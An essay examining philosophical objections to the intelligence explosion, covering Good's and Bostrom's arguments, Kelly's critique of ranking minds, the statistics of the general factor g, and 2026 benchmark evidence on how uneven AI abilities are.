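# Can intelligence be extrapolated beyond the human level? Philosophical objections to the intelligence explosion

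## What is the intelligence explosion argument, and where can it be attacked?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of machines designs a better one, until machines far exceed human ability. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this process would begin soon after somebody builds a machine that is better than people at designing machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) credits the idea with helping to move charitable money from global health to the prevention of catastrophes that AI might cause. He thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion is weak, as do many other critics, but they disagree about where the weakness lies.

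### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The three-sentence version that later writers quote comes from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than any human. Humans designed that machine, so a better designer should be able to produce something better still, though Good leaves this step implicit. The new machine is in turn a better designer than its predecessor, the process repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.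 Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument relies mostly on its definition. A machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at machine design, so that step needs no separate evidence. But the argument does not apply to a machine that outdoes people at chess, law and chemistry but designs machines no better than they do. Good's reasoning also gives some reason to think that each machine improves on the last, but no reason to think that the improvements stay large. If intelligence had a unit, and the first redesign added 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, every machine would be better than the one before it, but none would ever be more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

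Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who first used the word "singularity" for the event, repeated that forecast in his essay *Technological Singularity* and thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway. By December 2026, the strongest AI systems could often finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had settled some famous open problems in mathematics. It wrote most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and did a growing share of their research. But no system yet met Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass people in every intellectual activity.

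### Bostrom's definition and his formula

Most of the present debate uses terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind whose cognitive performance is far above the human level "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't depend on how the system works inside or whether it is conscious. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), the computer scientist Sebastian Benthall points out that an intelligence explosion would need much less than this, because the only domains that matter for starting one are those involved in making a system more intelligent.

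To discuss how fast a system might pass from human level to superintelligence, Bostrom uses a formula:

dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate at which the system's intelligence, I, changes over time. O is optimisation power, the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. It comes from the system itself, the team building it, and the rest of the world. R is recalcitrance, the amount of optimisation power needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level. If a project applies ten units of optimisation power a month and each unit of intelligence requires five, the system gains two units of intelligence a month.

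The equation is true by definition, as *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes. Forecasts therefore depend entirely on what one assumes about O and R as I increases. Bostrom's central assumption about O is that the system will at some point begin to supply most of the effort that improves it, which he calls the crossover. After that, any gain in intelligence also increases optimisation power.

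The outcome depends heavily on recalcitrance. If it stays constant while the system's own effort grows in step with its intelligence, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Outside effort alone had been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, capacity reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and it becomes infinite at 18 months. (He offers this as an illustration and expects physical limits to interrupt the growth before then.) Benthall considers the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, as it might if designers find the easy improvements first. The rising recalcitrance then offsets the system's growing effort, so growth settles towards a constant speed and there is no explosion.

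The same formula yields infinite intelligence in a year and a half or a steady climb, depending on recalcitrance, which nobody has measured. Bostrom gives reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low around the human level. For example, the project could buy more computers, or the machine could read a whole library in weeks. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Later developments support this objection. Developers trained language models on vast amounts of internet text when the models were still far below human level at most things, so that source of easy gains was largely used up before it could feed a sudden jump. Benthall's more basic complaint is that Bostrom supplies no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance.

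### Four claims

The reasoning of Good and Bostrom rests on four claims, and a critic who rejects one may accept the rest.

*Minds are comparable by intelligence.* Without this premise, "a better machine" has no definite meaning and the I in Bostrom's formula is undefined. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) remarks that Bostrom seems to place every intelligent agent on a single dimension of intelligence, and that he never discusses the matter at length. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* mainly objects that Bostrom's book neglects the question of what intelligence is. According to objections of this kind, intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities with no common measure, so there is often no answer to which of two minds is more intelligent.

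*The comparison extends above humans.* Bostrom draws a line from mouse to chimpanzee to village idiot to Einstein, with the last two almost touching, and an arrow for AI that continues past them. Thorstad quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who ask for a machine two to three orders of magnitude (a hundred to a thousand times) above the human level. One objection is that the available measures come from human tests and human lives and mean nothing beyond the top of the human range. Another is that some problems are so hard that no mind could get far above the human level at solving them.

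*Gains in intelligence compound.* The shrinking series of improvements above would defeat this claim, which also draws the objections about diminishing returns, bottlenecks and growth curves that flatten. Benthall uses the example of a system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence. It can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. After that it needs better data or better machines, and both have to come from outside. Some proponents already account for the hardware limit. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production, and expects the software loop to come first because new factories take so long to build. Benthall's argument counts against an intelligence explosion in a machine cut off from outside resources, but much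 less against one in a laboratory with money to spend on chips.

*More intelligence brings more power over the world.* Good's "last invention" and Bostrom's fear that one system could come to dominate everyone else both rely on this premise. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. More recently, Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that an agent's effect on the world also depends on its knowledge and permissions, and that greater intelligence doesn't make a physical experiment run faster.

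Some of these claims matter more to the argument than others. If minds cannot be compared by intelligence, the other three claims do not refer to anything as worded, and a defender has to reword them, as David Chalmers has tried to do by avoiding the word "intelligence". If gains fail to compound, machines might still pass humans by a wide margin, but slowly and with people doing much of the work. If intelligence does not bring power, an explosion could happen but change less than either side expects.

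### Kurzweil's argument is a different one

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also predicts a singularity, but he argues from a trend, though many readers take his argument to be the same as Good's. In Müller's summary, Kurzweil starts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and projects the growth of computing power. He expected supercomputers to match the capacity of the human brain by 2010, people to upload their minds by 2030, and the singularity to arrive in 2045.

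Good's argument does not depend on a trend. It would hold even if progress towards the first ultraintelligent machine had been slow and erratic, and it implies no date; his remark about the twentieth century was a separate guess. Kurzweil could be right about computing power even if no machine ever designed another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distinguished "accelerating change" from "intelligence explosion" as schools of thought on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). A third school, the "event horizon", holds that the world after the arrival of superhuman minds is unpredictable. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, associates Kurzweil with accelerating change, Good with the explosion and Vinge with the event horizon.

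Critics often cite one argument but answer the other. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten quotes Good's passage as the essence of the theory, then turns to growth rates. Computing capacity has grown by about 60 per cent a year, but he says exponential growth is common and nothing special follows from it. A true mathematical singularity would need growth faster than any exponential, and he finds virtually nothing in nature or society that grows like that. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this last point, noting that the growth rate of the human population rose over history from about 0.001 per cent a year to about 1 per cent. Another reader objected, correctly in Good's case, that neither Good nor Vinge had included exponential growth in the definition. Felten's point counts against Bostrom's 18-month curve,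 if the curve is taken literally, but does not affect Good's reasoning about designers and their designs.

Critics are only partly to blame for the confusion, since Bostrom chose his 18-month doubling time to fit Moore's law. The distinction still matters because if chips stop improving, Kurzweil's argument loses its main premise, while Good's loses only one of several ways a machine might improve its successor.

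### No explosion, no support, no meaning

Objections also differ in how much they assert. Some critics say there will be no explosion. That is itself a forecast, so it needs a reason, such as a ceiling that no designer could get past. Others say only that the prediction is unsupported, which puts the burden of proof on the people who predict an explosion, and better evidence could answer them. A third objection is that the prediction has no clear meaning, and answering it takes a definition rather than more evidence. This objection is hard to combine with the claim that there will be no explosion, because a prediction without a clear meaning can't be false.

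Writers don't keep these positions as separate as they should. Early on, Thorstad says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. Yet he says his five reasons place a burden on its advocates, and grants that they do not make an explosion physically impossible. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, so his case rests on growth alone. Benthall rejects the possibility of a runaway superintelligence in his abstract, but by the end he says his arguments are not decisive. The arguments in both papers back the middle position, that the prediction lacks support, and are stronger when read that way.

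Vaclav Smil and Gwern Branwen, who also come up constantly, are on opposite sides of this debate, though they are often grouped together. Smil, a scientist who has written at length about energy and growth, is a sceptic. He distrusts forecasts that extend a period of fast growth into the future, and he thinks much of the talk about AI is hype. His doubts apply more directly to Kurzweil than to Good. Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in his best-known essay on the subject that the limits of computation give no reason to expect machines to stop improving near the human level.

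## Can minds be ranked from less to more intelligent?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made the best-known attack on the first claim, that minds can be compared by intelligence, in his essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI".

### Kelly's objection

Kelly (2017) lists five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and sets a counter-claim against each:

1. Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning.
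2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AI systems won't either.
3. Cost will limit how far anyone can reproduce human thinking in another material.
4. The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

A critic could accept that minds have a ranking and still hold any of the last four.

Kelly says that technical people tend to picture intelligence as Bostrom does, as a single line like loudness in decibels, which makes it easy to imagine increasing it past the human level. He tests this picture by asking for the correct ranking of eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. Zoologists have found large differences in how animals think, and they have many measures for different kinds of cognition but no single measure that covers them all. A squirrel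 can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do, though its other abilities are weak compared with a person's.

Kelly replaces the single line from less to more intelligent with a space of many dimensions, in which minds differ without one being simply above another. A calculator outdoes everybody at arithmetic and a search engine outdoes everybody at recall, but nobody calls either superhuman, because people do so many other things better. Kelly expects future combinations of artificial minds to exceed people in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares them to physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

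One of Kelly's supporting arguments is much weaker. He uses a circular tree of life from David Hillis of the University of Texas, with every living species on the rim, to show that bacteria, cockroaches and humans are equally evolved. They are equally evolved in the sense that each has about three billion years of ancestry, but species with equally long ancestries can still be ranked on a particular trait, as cheetahs and tortoises can be ranked on speed.

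Müller makes the same complaint in mathematical terms. He says Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that the set of intelligent agents is "well-ordered", meaning that any two members can be ranked and every non-empty part of the set has a lowest member. For a finite number of agents, the second condition follows from the first. The assumption is then that, of any two different minds, one ranks above the other, and Kelly's list of animals looks like a counterexample.

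### Ranking without a single dimension

Minds that don't form a single line can still allow many comparisons. Suppose somebody scores three minds from 0 to 10 on three abilities.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Mind B | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Mind C | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Mind A *dominates* Mind B, which means that it is at least as good at every task considered and better at some. To give each mind a single score, we have to choose weights for how much each ability counts. Any positive weights rank A above B, because A's lead is three times the weight on mathematics plus three times the weight on writing.

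The ranking of A and C depends on how the three abilities are weighted. If they count equally, A averages 7 and C about 5.7. If navigation counts for 60 per cent and mathematics and writing for 20 per cent each, C averages 7.0 and A 6.6. C overtakes A when navigation's weight passes about 54 per cent, provided the other two share the rest equally. Two people who disagree about whether A or C is more intelligent may agree on every score and differ only about the weights.

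Mathematicians call an ordering like this a partial order. No mind dominates itself, and if A dominates B and B dominates a fourth mind, then A dominates the fourth, but some pairs have no ranking. One mind dominates another exactly when it has the higher total under every choice of positive weights. If the other mind is better at even one ability, enough weight on that ability will reverse the result. Dominance also needs no unit of intelligence, because it uses only the order of the scores within each ability. Nobody has to decide how many points of navigation equal a point of mathematics.

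Kelly has a statistical point in his favour. If abilities were unrelated and two minds were equally likely to be better at each one, one mind would be better at all of them a quarter of the time with three abilities, but only about once in 500 times with ten. Clear rankings over a long list of abilities therefore require either that the abilities tend to rise together or that the gap between the minds is very large.

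Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to be far ahead of people in "virtually all domains of interest". It compares them one domain at a time, so it doesn't require a total score. A machine that was far above people in 98 domains out of 100 and below them in two would presumably qualify. If all the gaps were the same size, a critic could rank people ahead only by giving those two domains more than half of the total weight. The definition therefore requires near-dominance, but it doesn't require intelligence to be a single dimension. People can still disagree about which domains are "of interest", but that is a much smaller problem than the definition having no meaning. Good's definition is stricter and requires full dominance, since his machine surpasses everyone in all intellectual activities.

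Kelly's own forecast has the same form. He predicts that no one entity will do everything people do, but better, which is to say that no machine will dominate humans. He may well be right, but his forecast makes sense only if "better than humans at everything" means something, and that is a good reading of "smarter than humans".

Even if each machine in a series nearly dominates the one before it, the last may not nearly dominate the first. This matters for an intelligence explosion, which would involve a long series of improvements. Suppose three successive machines score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three tasks. The second beats the first on two of the tasks and the third beats the second on two, but the first also beats the third on two. With a hundred tasks, each machine could beat its predecessor on 99 of them and the hundredth redesign could still reproduce the original. A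 perfect circle is unlikely in practice, because developers would notice a system losing a whole ability. But even if every generation is better than the last at most tasks, we can conclude that the final machine is far better than the first only if we also assume that the losses don't pile up.

### Strength, speed and other loose words

The blogger Scott Alexander defends the ordinary use of the word "intelligence" in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He says that an intelligence explosion only needs intelligence to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist", as a bundle of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. It doesn't require an essence of strength. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold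 Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might win at boxing and the other lift more. Likewise, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

Tyson and the grandmother are like A and B in the table, and Tyson and Schwarzenegger are like A and C. Alexander also says the concept of strength would be worthless if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight. He thinks intelligence is a useful concept by this standard, largely because people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

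Alexander expects that a big enough and cleverly arranged neural network with plenty of training data would be smarter than people in many ways. It might not be smarter in every way, but humans don't beat chimpanzees in every way either, and he thinks it would lead in enough ways for the comparison to seem apt. An intelligence explosion doesn't need a more precise concept than this. By analogy, if somebody locks steroids in a box with a very tight lid, a person strong enough to open it can become stronger still. He says this shows only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

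The computer scientist Stuart Russell also uses the example of chimpanzees in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. He concedes to Kelly that nobody can strictly rank all humans by intelligence, and that it is "quite meaningless" to compare the Go program AlphaGo with Google's search engine. But he argues that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension, and would then be smarter even by Kelly's standards.

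Russell adds that a machine wouldn't have to go that far. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, "smarter than a chimpanzee" would therefore be meaningless too, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

Russell's example works against Kelly, but it also changes the basis of the comparison. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans lead in the abilities that determine who has control. Russell is in effect weighting abilities by their consequences. That is sensible if the worry is about losing control to machines, but it assumes that a lead in those abilities brings power, which is one of the claims in dispute.

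Both replies work less well for machines whose strengths are distributed very differently from a person's. Tyson and the grandmother have the same kind of body. A forklift can lift far more than Tyson, but it can't box, wrestle or open a jar, and most people would find it odd to ask whether it is stronger than him in general. Likewise, "faster" needs a distance, because a sprinter beats a marathon runner over 100 metres and loses over 42 kilometres. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a similar pattern in a 2025 comparison of AI agents and human experts. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when each had two hours, but half as high when each had 32. An airliner, though, is faster than both runners over any long distance. Loose words like "stronger" and "faster" apply clearly when one side has a large lead across most of what the word covers, but an enormous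 lead in only one part, like the calculator's in arithmetic, is not enough.

*contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* objects that the concept of intelligence needs to be broken up for AI, because AI models consist of several distinct functions. That would be a problem for predicting one ability from another, but not for dominance, which compares results regardless of how a system produced them.

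A recent essay in the magazine Persuasion goes further than Kelly's, treating intelligence as a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue, and calling the comparison of machines with people "a fool's errand". Yet it accepts that machines are proficient at specific tasks, and dominance requires nothing more. The essay is more convincing about the choice of tasks. Lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a machine that passes the exam may still be unable to practise law. A fair comparison has to include the work that people do in their jobs.

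### How uneven AI was in 2026

AI researchers call the irregular boundary of what a system can do the "jagged frontier". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) traces the name to an experiment with 758 consultants. With a language model, they did much better on tasks within its abilities, but worse on an equally hard task outside them. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the related term "jagged intelligence". According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, he contrasted it with the human brain, in which many abilities improve together from birth to adulthood. The same article cites researchers who conclude that AI is different from human intelligence, better at some tasks and worse at others, which is close to what Kelly wrote in 2017.

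The best AI systems have scored higher than people on some tests. In 2025 models reached 93 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which human experts score 81.2 per cent, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and its designers had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent, in a setup that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the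 real world often has neither.

AI scored far below people on other measures. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. In mid-2026 the best system, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 16.1 per cent of projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The best model in the AI Index, whose figures predate the newest systems, read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, though Bostrom's definition covers cognitive performance and might not count everything these tasks require.

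The best systems also had trouble answering easy questions correctly every time. Oran Kelly (not the essayist), Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* on elementary questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a question counted as right only if the model answered every repeat and close variant of it correctly. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

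Many of these gaps were closing, some very quickly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, while people had solved all 135 of its games. Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and Astra's results followed in September. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight months. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress within six months even on the elementary questions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work from their own research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by the standards they apply to people. The best models averaged 65 per cent. In an earlier trial, AI had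 failed every task that a colleague of theirs took from his own job.

Test scores can make a gap look narrower than it is, because developers can train for a test once they know its format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5. The model improved much less over Opus 4.8 on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. So a newer and generally stronger model was not better than an older one at everything, even within a single kind of puzzle.

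But tests can also make AI look worse than it is, because their designers look for questions that models still get wrong. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so the exam doesn't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use. Any list of failures also goes out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends that when researchers find something AI agents cannot do, they test it again on each new model.

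### What remains of the objection

Kelly is right that there is no single line. In late 2026, whether the best AI was smarter than a person depended, as with A and C, on what one counted. The objection also causes trouble for Bostrom's formula. Anyone can turn a set of abilities into a single number I by fixing weights, but the speed of progress then depends on those weights. AI went from almost nothing to at least 60 per cent on unfamiliar puzzle games in six months, but only from 2.5 to 16 per cent on freelance projects in eight. Neither result measured how fast "intelligence" was growing, and a forecast that mentions only I leaves unclear which of the two it is about.

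But superintelligence, as Good or Bostrom defines it, is still a meaningful idea. A machine could lead people by a wide margin in nearly every domain even if intelligence has many dimensions, and whether one will is a question of fact. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists where people still had a real advantage in mid-2026: reliability over long tasks, genuine novelty, knowing what one doesn't know, learning from few examples, and physical action. It adds that this advantage had been shrinking benchmark by benchmark. If that continues for long enough, the remaining human strengths will increasingly be narrow exceptions, like the chimpanzee's memory for digits.

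Kelly would answer that no design can be best at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. This objection is about engineering, and it is much better than the one about meaning. How much it matters depends partly on whether abilities improve together. If progress in one usually brings progress in the others, a machine could come to lead in almost all of them without anyone working on each one. Otherwise, someone will have to close each gap separately.

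## Does the general factor in test scores show that general intelligence is real?

People who do well on one mental test usually score above average on others too, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The single dimension that best summarises it is the general factor, or *g*. If *g* is one thing in the mind that drives every ability, a designer who found its counterpart in machines could increase it and expect every ability to improve. Nobody seriously disputes that the scores correlate, but psychologists have argued for more than a century about why.

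### Spearman's schoolchildren

The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904. He tested children at a village school in Berkshire and at a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. At the second school he compared six measures: examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, musical ability, and how well the boys could tell two similar tones apart. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither score tends to rise or fall with the other. All the correlations between the measures were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and telling tones apart. Oddly, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics than with telling tones apart.

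Spearman concluded that one common function runs through all intellectual activity, and that it wholly accounts for the correlation between any two subjects, except closely related ones such as Latin grammar and Latin translation. He called this the "Universal Unity of the Intellective Function" and declined to discuss what the function was. Larger data sets later showed that a single factor can't fully explain these correlations. Psychologists responded by keeping the general factor, g, and adding narrower factors beneath it.

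### From a table of correlations to one factor

Principal component analysis is a common way to extract a general factor. The analyst first rescales every test so that its scores have a variance, a measure of spread, of 1. Five tests then have a total variance of 5. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that has the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone could increase the variance. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, and dividing that by the number of tests gives the share of the total variance that the component explains.

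Suppose that five tests all correlate with one another at 0.82. No test differs from the rest, so all the weights are equal, at 1/√5. The variance of the weighted sum is then a fifth of everything in the five-by-five correlation table, which contains five 1s (each test with itself) and twenty entries of 0.82:

(5 + 20 × 0.82) / 5 = 1 + 4 × 0.82 = 4.28

The first component explains 4.28 out of 5, or about 86 per cent. Each of the other four has an eigenvalue of only 0.18.

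If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is r + (1 − r)/k. With more than a few tests, this share is essentially the average correlation. Human mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, so a dozen of them should give a first component with 50 to 54 per cent of the variance. That is in the middle of the 40 to 60 per cent that *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives for g. In *Factor Models*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2016) describes extracting components as pure algebra, which starts from the correlations and requires no assumption about where they came from.

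### Many abilities that look like one

A statistical factor need not be a cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with thermometers and economic indexes. Readings from several mediocre thermometers in different places correlate, and the factor behind them is temperature, which causes each reading. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures but doesn't cause any of them. We can't tell from the correlations between test scores alone whether g, the general factor, is more like temperature or an economic index.

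Shalizi's essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) argues that the usual evidence gives no support to the claim that g is a cause. Any set of positively correlated measurements has a leading factor that correlates positively with all of them. When Shalizi's students analysed ten attributes of car models, the first factor rose with price, engine size, weight, horsepower and number of passengers, so it amounted to the size of the car. That factor is a fair summary of the data, but no part of the car corresponds to it. Shalizi also generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and on average a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance.

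The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that a general factor can appear without a general ability. In his model, the mind contains many independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each with a variance of 1 across people, and each test adds up a random 500. Two tests will share about 250 elements. The shared elements contribute 250 units of covariance and each test has a variance of 500, so the correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. The model therefore produces correlations about as large as those psychologists find in people, even though strength in one element does not predict strength in any other.

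Shalizi ran a version with 11 tests, the number in one widely used IQ battery, and 2,766 independent abilities. In his first run, one factor described 48 per cent of the variance among 1,000 simulated people, and the scores passed a standard check for whether a single factor was enough. The average share over a thousand repeats was 29 per cent. He doesn't offer this as a serious account of thinking, and he admits that it produces too clean a factor, since real intelligence tests fail the same check. He compares relying on factor analysis to reading the time from a stopped watch, which may happen to be right but is no evidence of the time.

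Sampling models have problems of their own. Van der Maas and colleagues report objections from the psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen, including that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability when shared elements would lead us to expect wider harm. (They add that some of the evidence behind these objections is uncertain.)

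Their own alternative is mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A bigger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out new words. For each ability x, they write

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

The first term is growth at rate a towards a personal limit K, which depends on genes and environment. The second term is the help that the ability gets from all the others, with M as the strength of each link. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives, or xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. If two abilities have links of 0.25 in both directions, and their limits are uncorrelated and vary equally across people, the adult abilities correlate at 2 × 0.25/(1 + 0.25²), or 0.47. This again matches the human data, although the model has no common cause.

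Mutualism also makes a testable prediction about how individuals change over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and the reverse also held. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model in which g drove them. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same result in 227 children aged six to eight. These studies are better evidence than another correlation table would be, though they cover only two abilities.

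### What g has going for it

Defenders of g argue that it is too stable and too useful a predictor to be a quirk of one test. David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which separately designed batteries of tests, meant to measure different abilities, gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. He also cites findings that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

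But neither fact requires a single cause. In Thomson's model, if two separate batteries each have 20 tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the total scores on the two batteries correlate at 20 × 0.5/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 0.95. Shalizi adds that psychologists validate new intelligence tests by checking that they correlate with the old ones, so some of the agreement is built in. He grants for the sake of argument that IQ predicts success, but notes that a score combining IQ, fitness and good looks would probably predict it even better, even though that score isn't a single trait.

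The positive manifold still weakens Kevin Kelly's case against ranking minds, whatever its cause. The chance that one of two people is better at all ten of ten abilities is about 1 in 500 if the abilities are unrelated, but 2 in 11 if they correlate at 0.5 and follow bell curves. So one person beats another on every ability far more often than Kelly's many separate dimensions would suggest, though most pairs still have no clear ranking.

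### The same analysis on language models

Researchers have since run these analyses on AI systems, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023; published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024) analysed 591 models, the number left after near-duplicates were removed from 3,862 in a public repository. The 12 tests covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. Both figures are higher than is usual for people.

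The tests were narrower than a human battery, with nothing on visual or spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the factor. They call it "artificial general ability" because they think it may reflect achievement (what a model has absorbed in training) more than intelligence (how it copes with something new). They leave the question open, although Krakauer describes them as concluding that it is achievement. They also found that the factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Size, which is not itself an ability, is therefore a plausible common cause of a model's scores on different tests.

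Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the table was empty. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those, the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. He then dropped the science benchmark and analysed each period separately:

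| Models released | Number of models | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period includes the first "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Krakauer's interpretation, the general factor grew stronger while every laboratory was building bigger versions of the same thing, then weakened as they began to specialise. The models' scores rose throughout.

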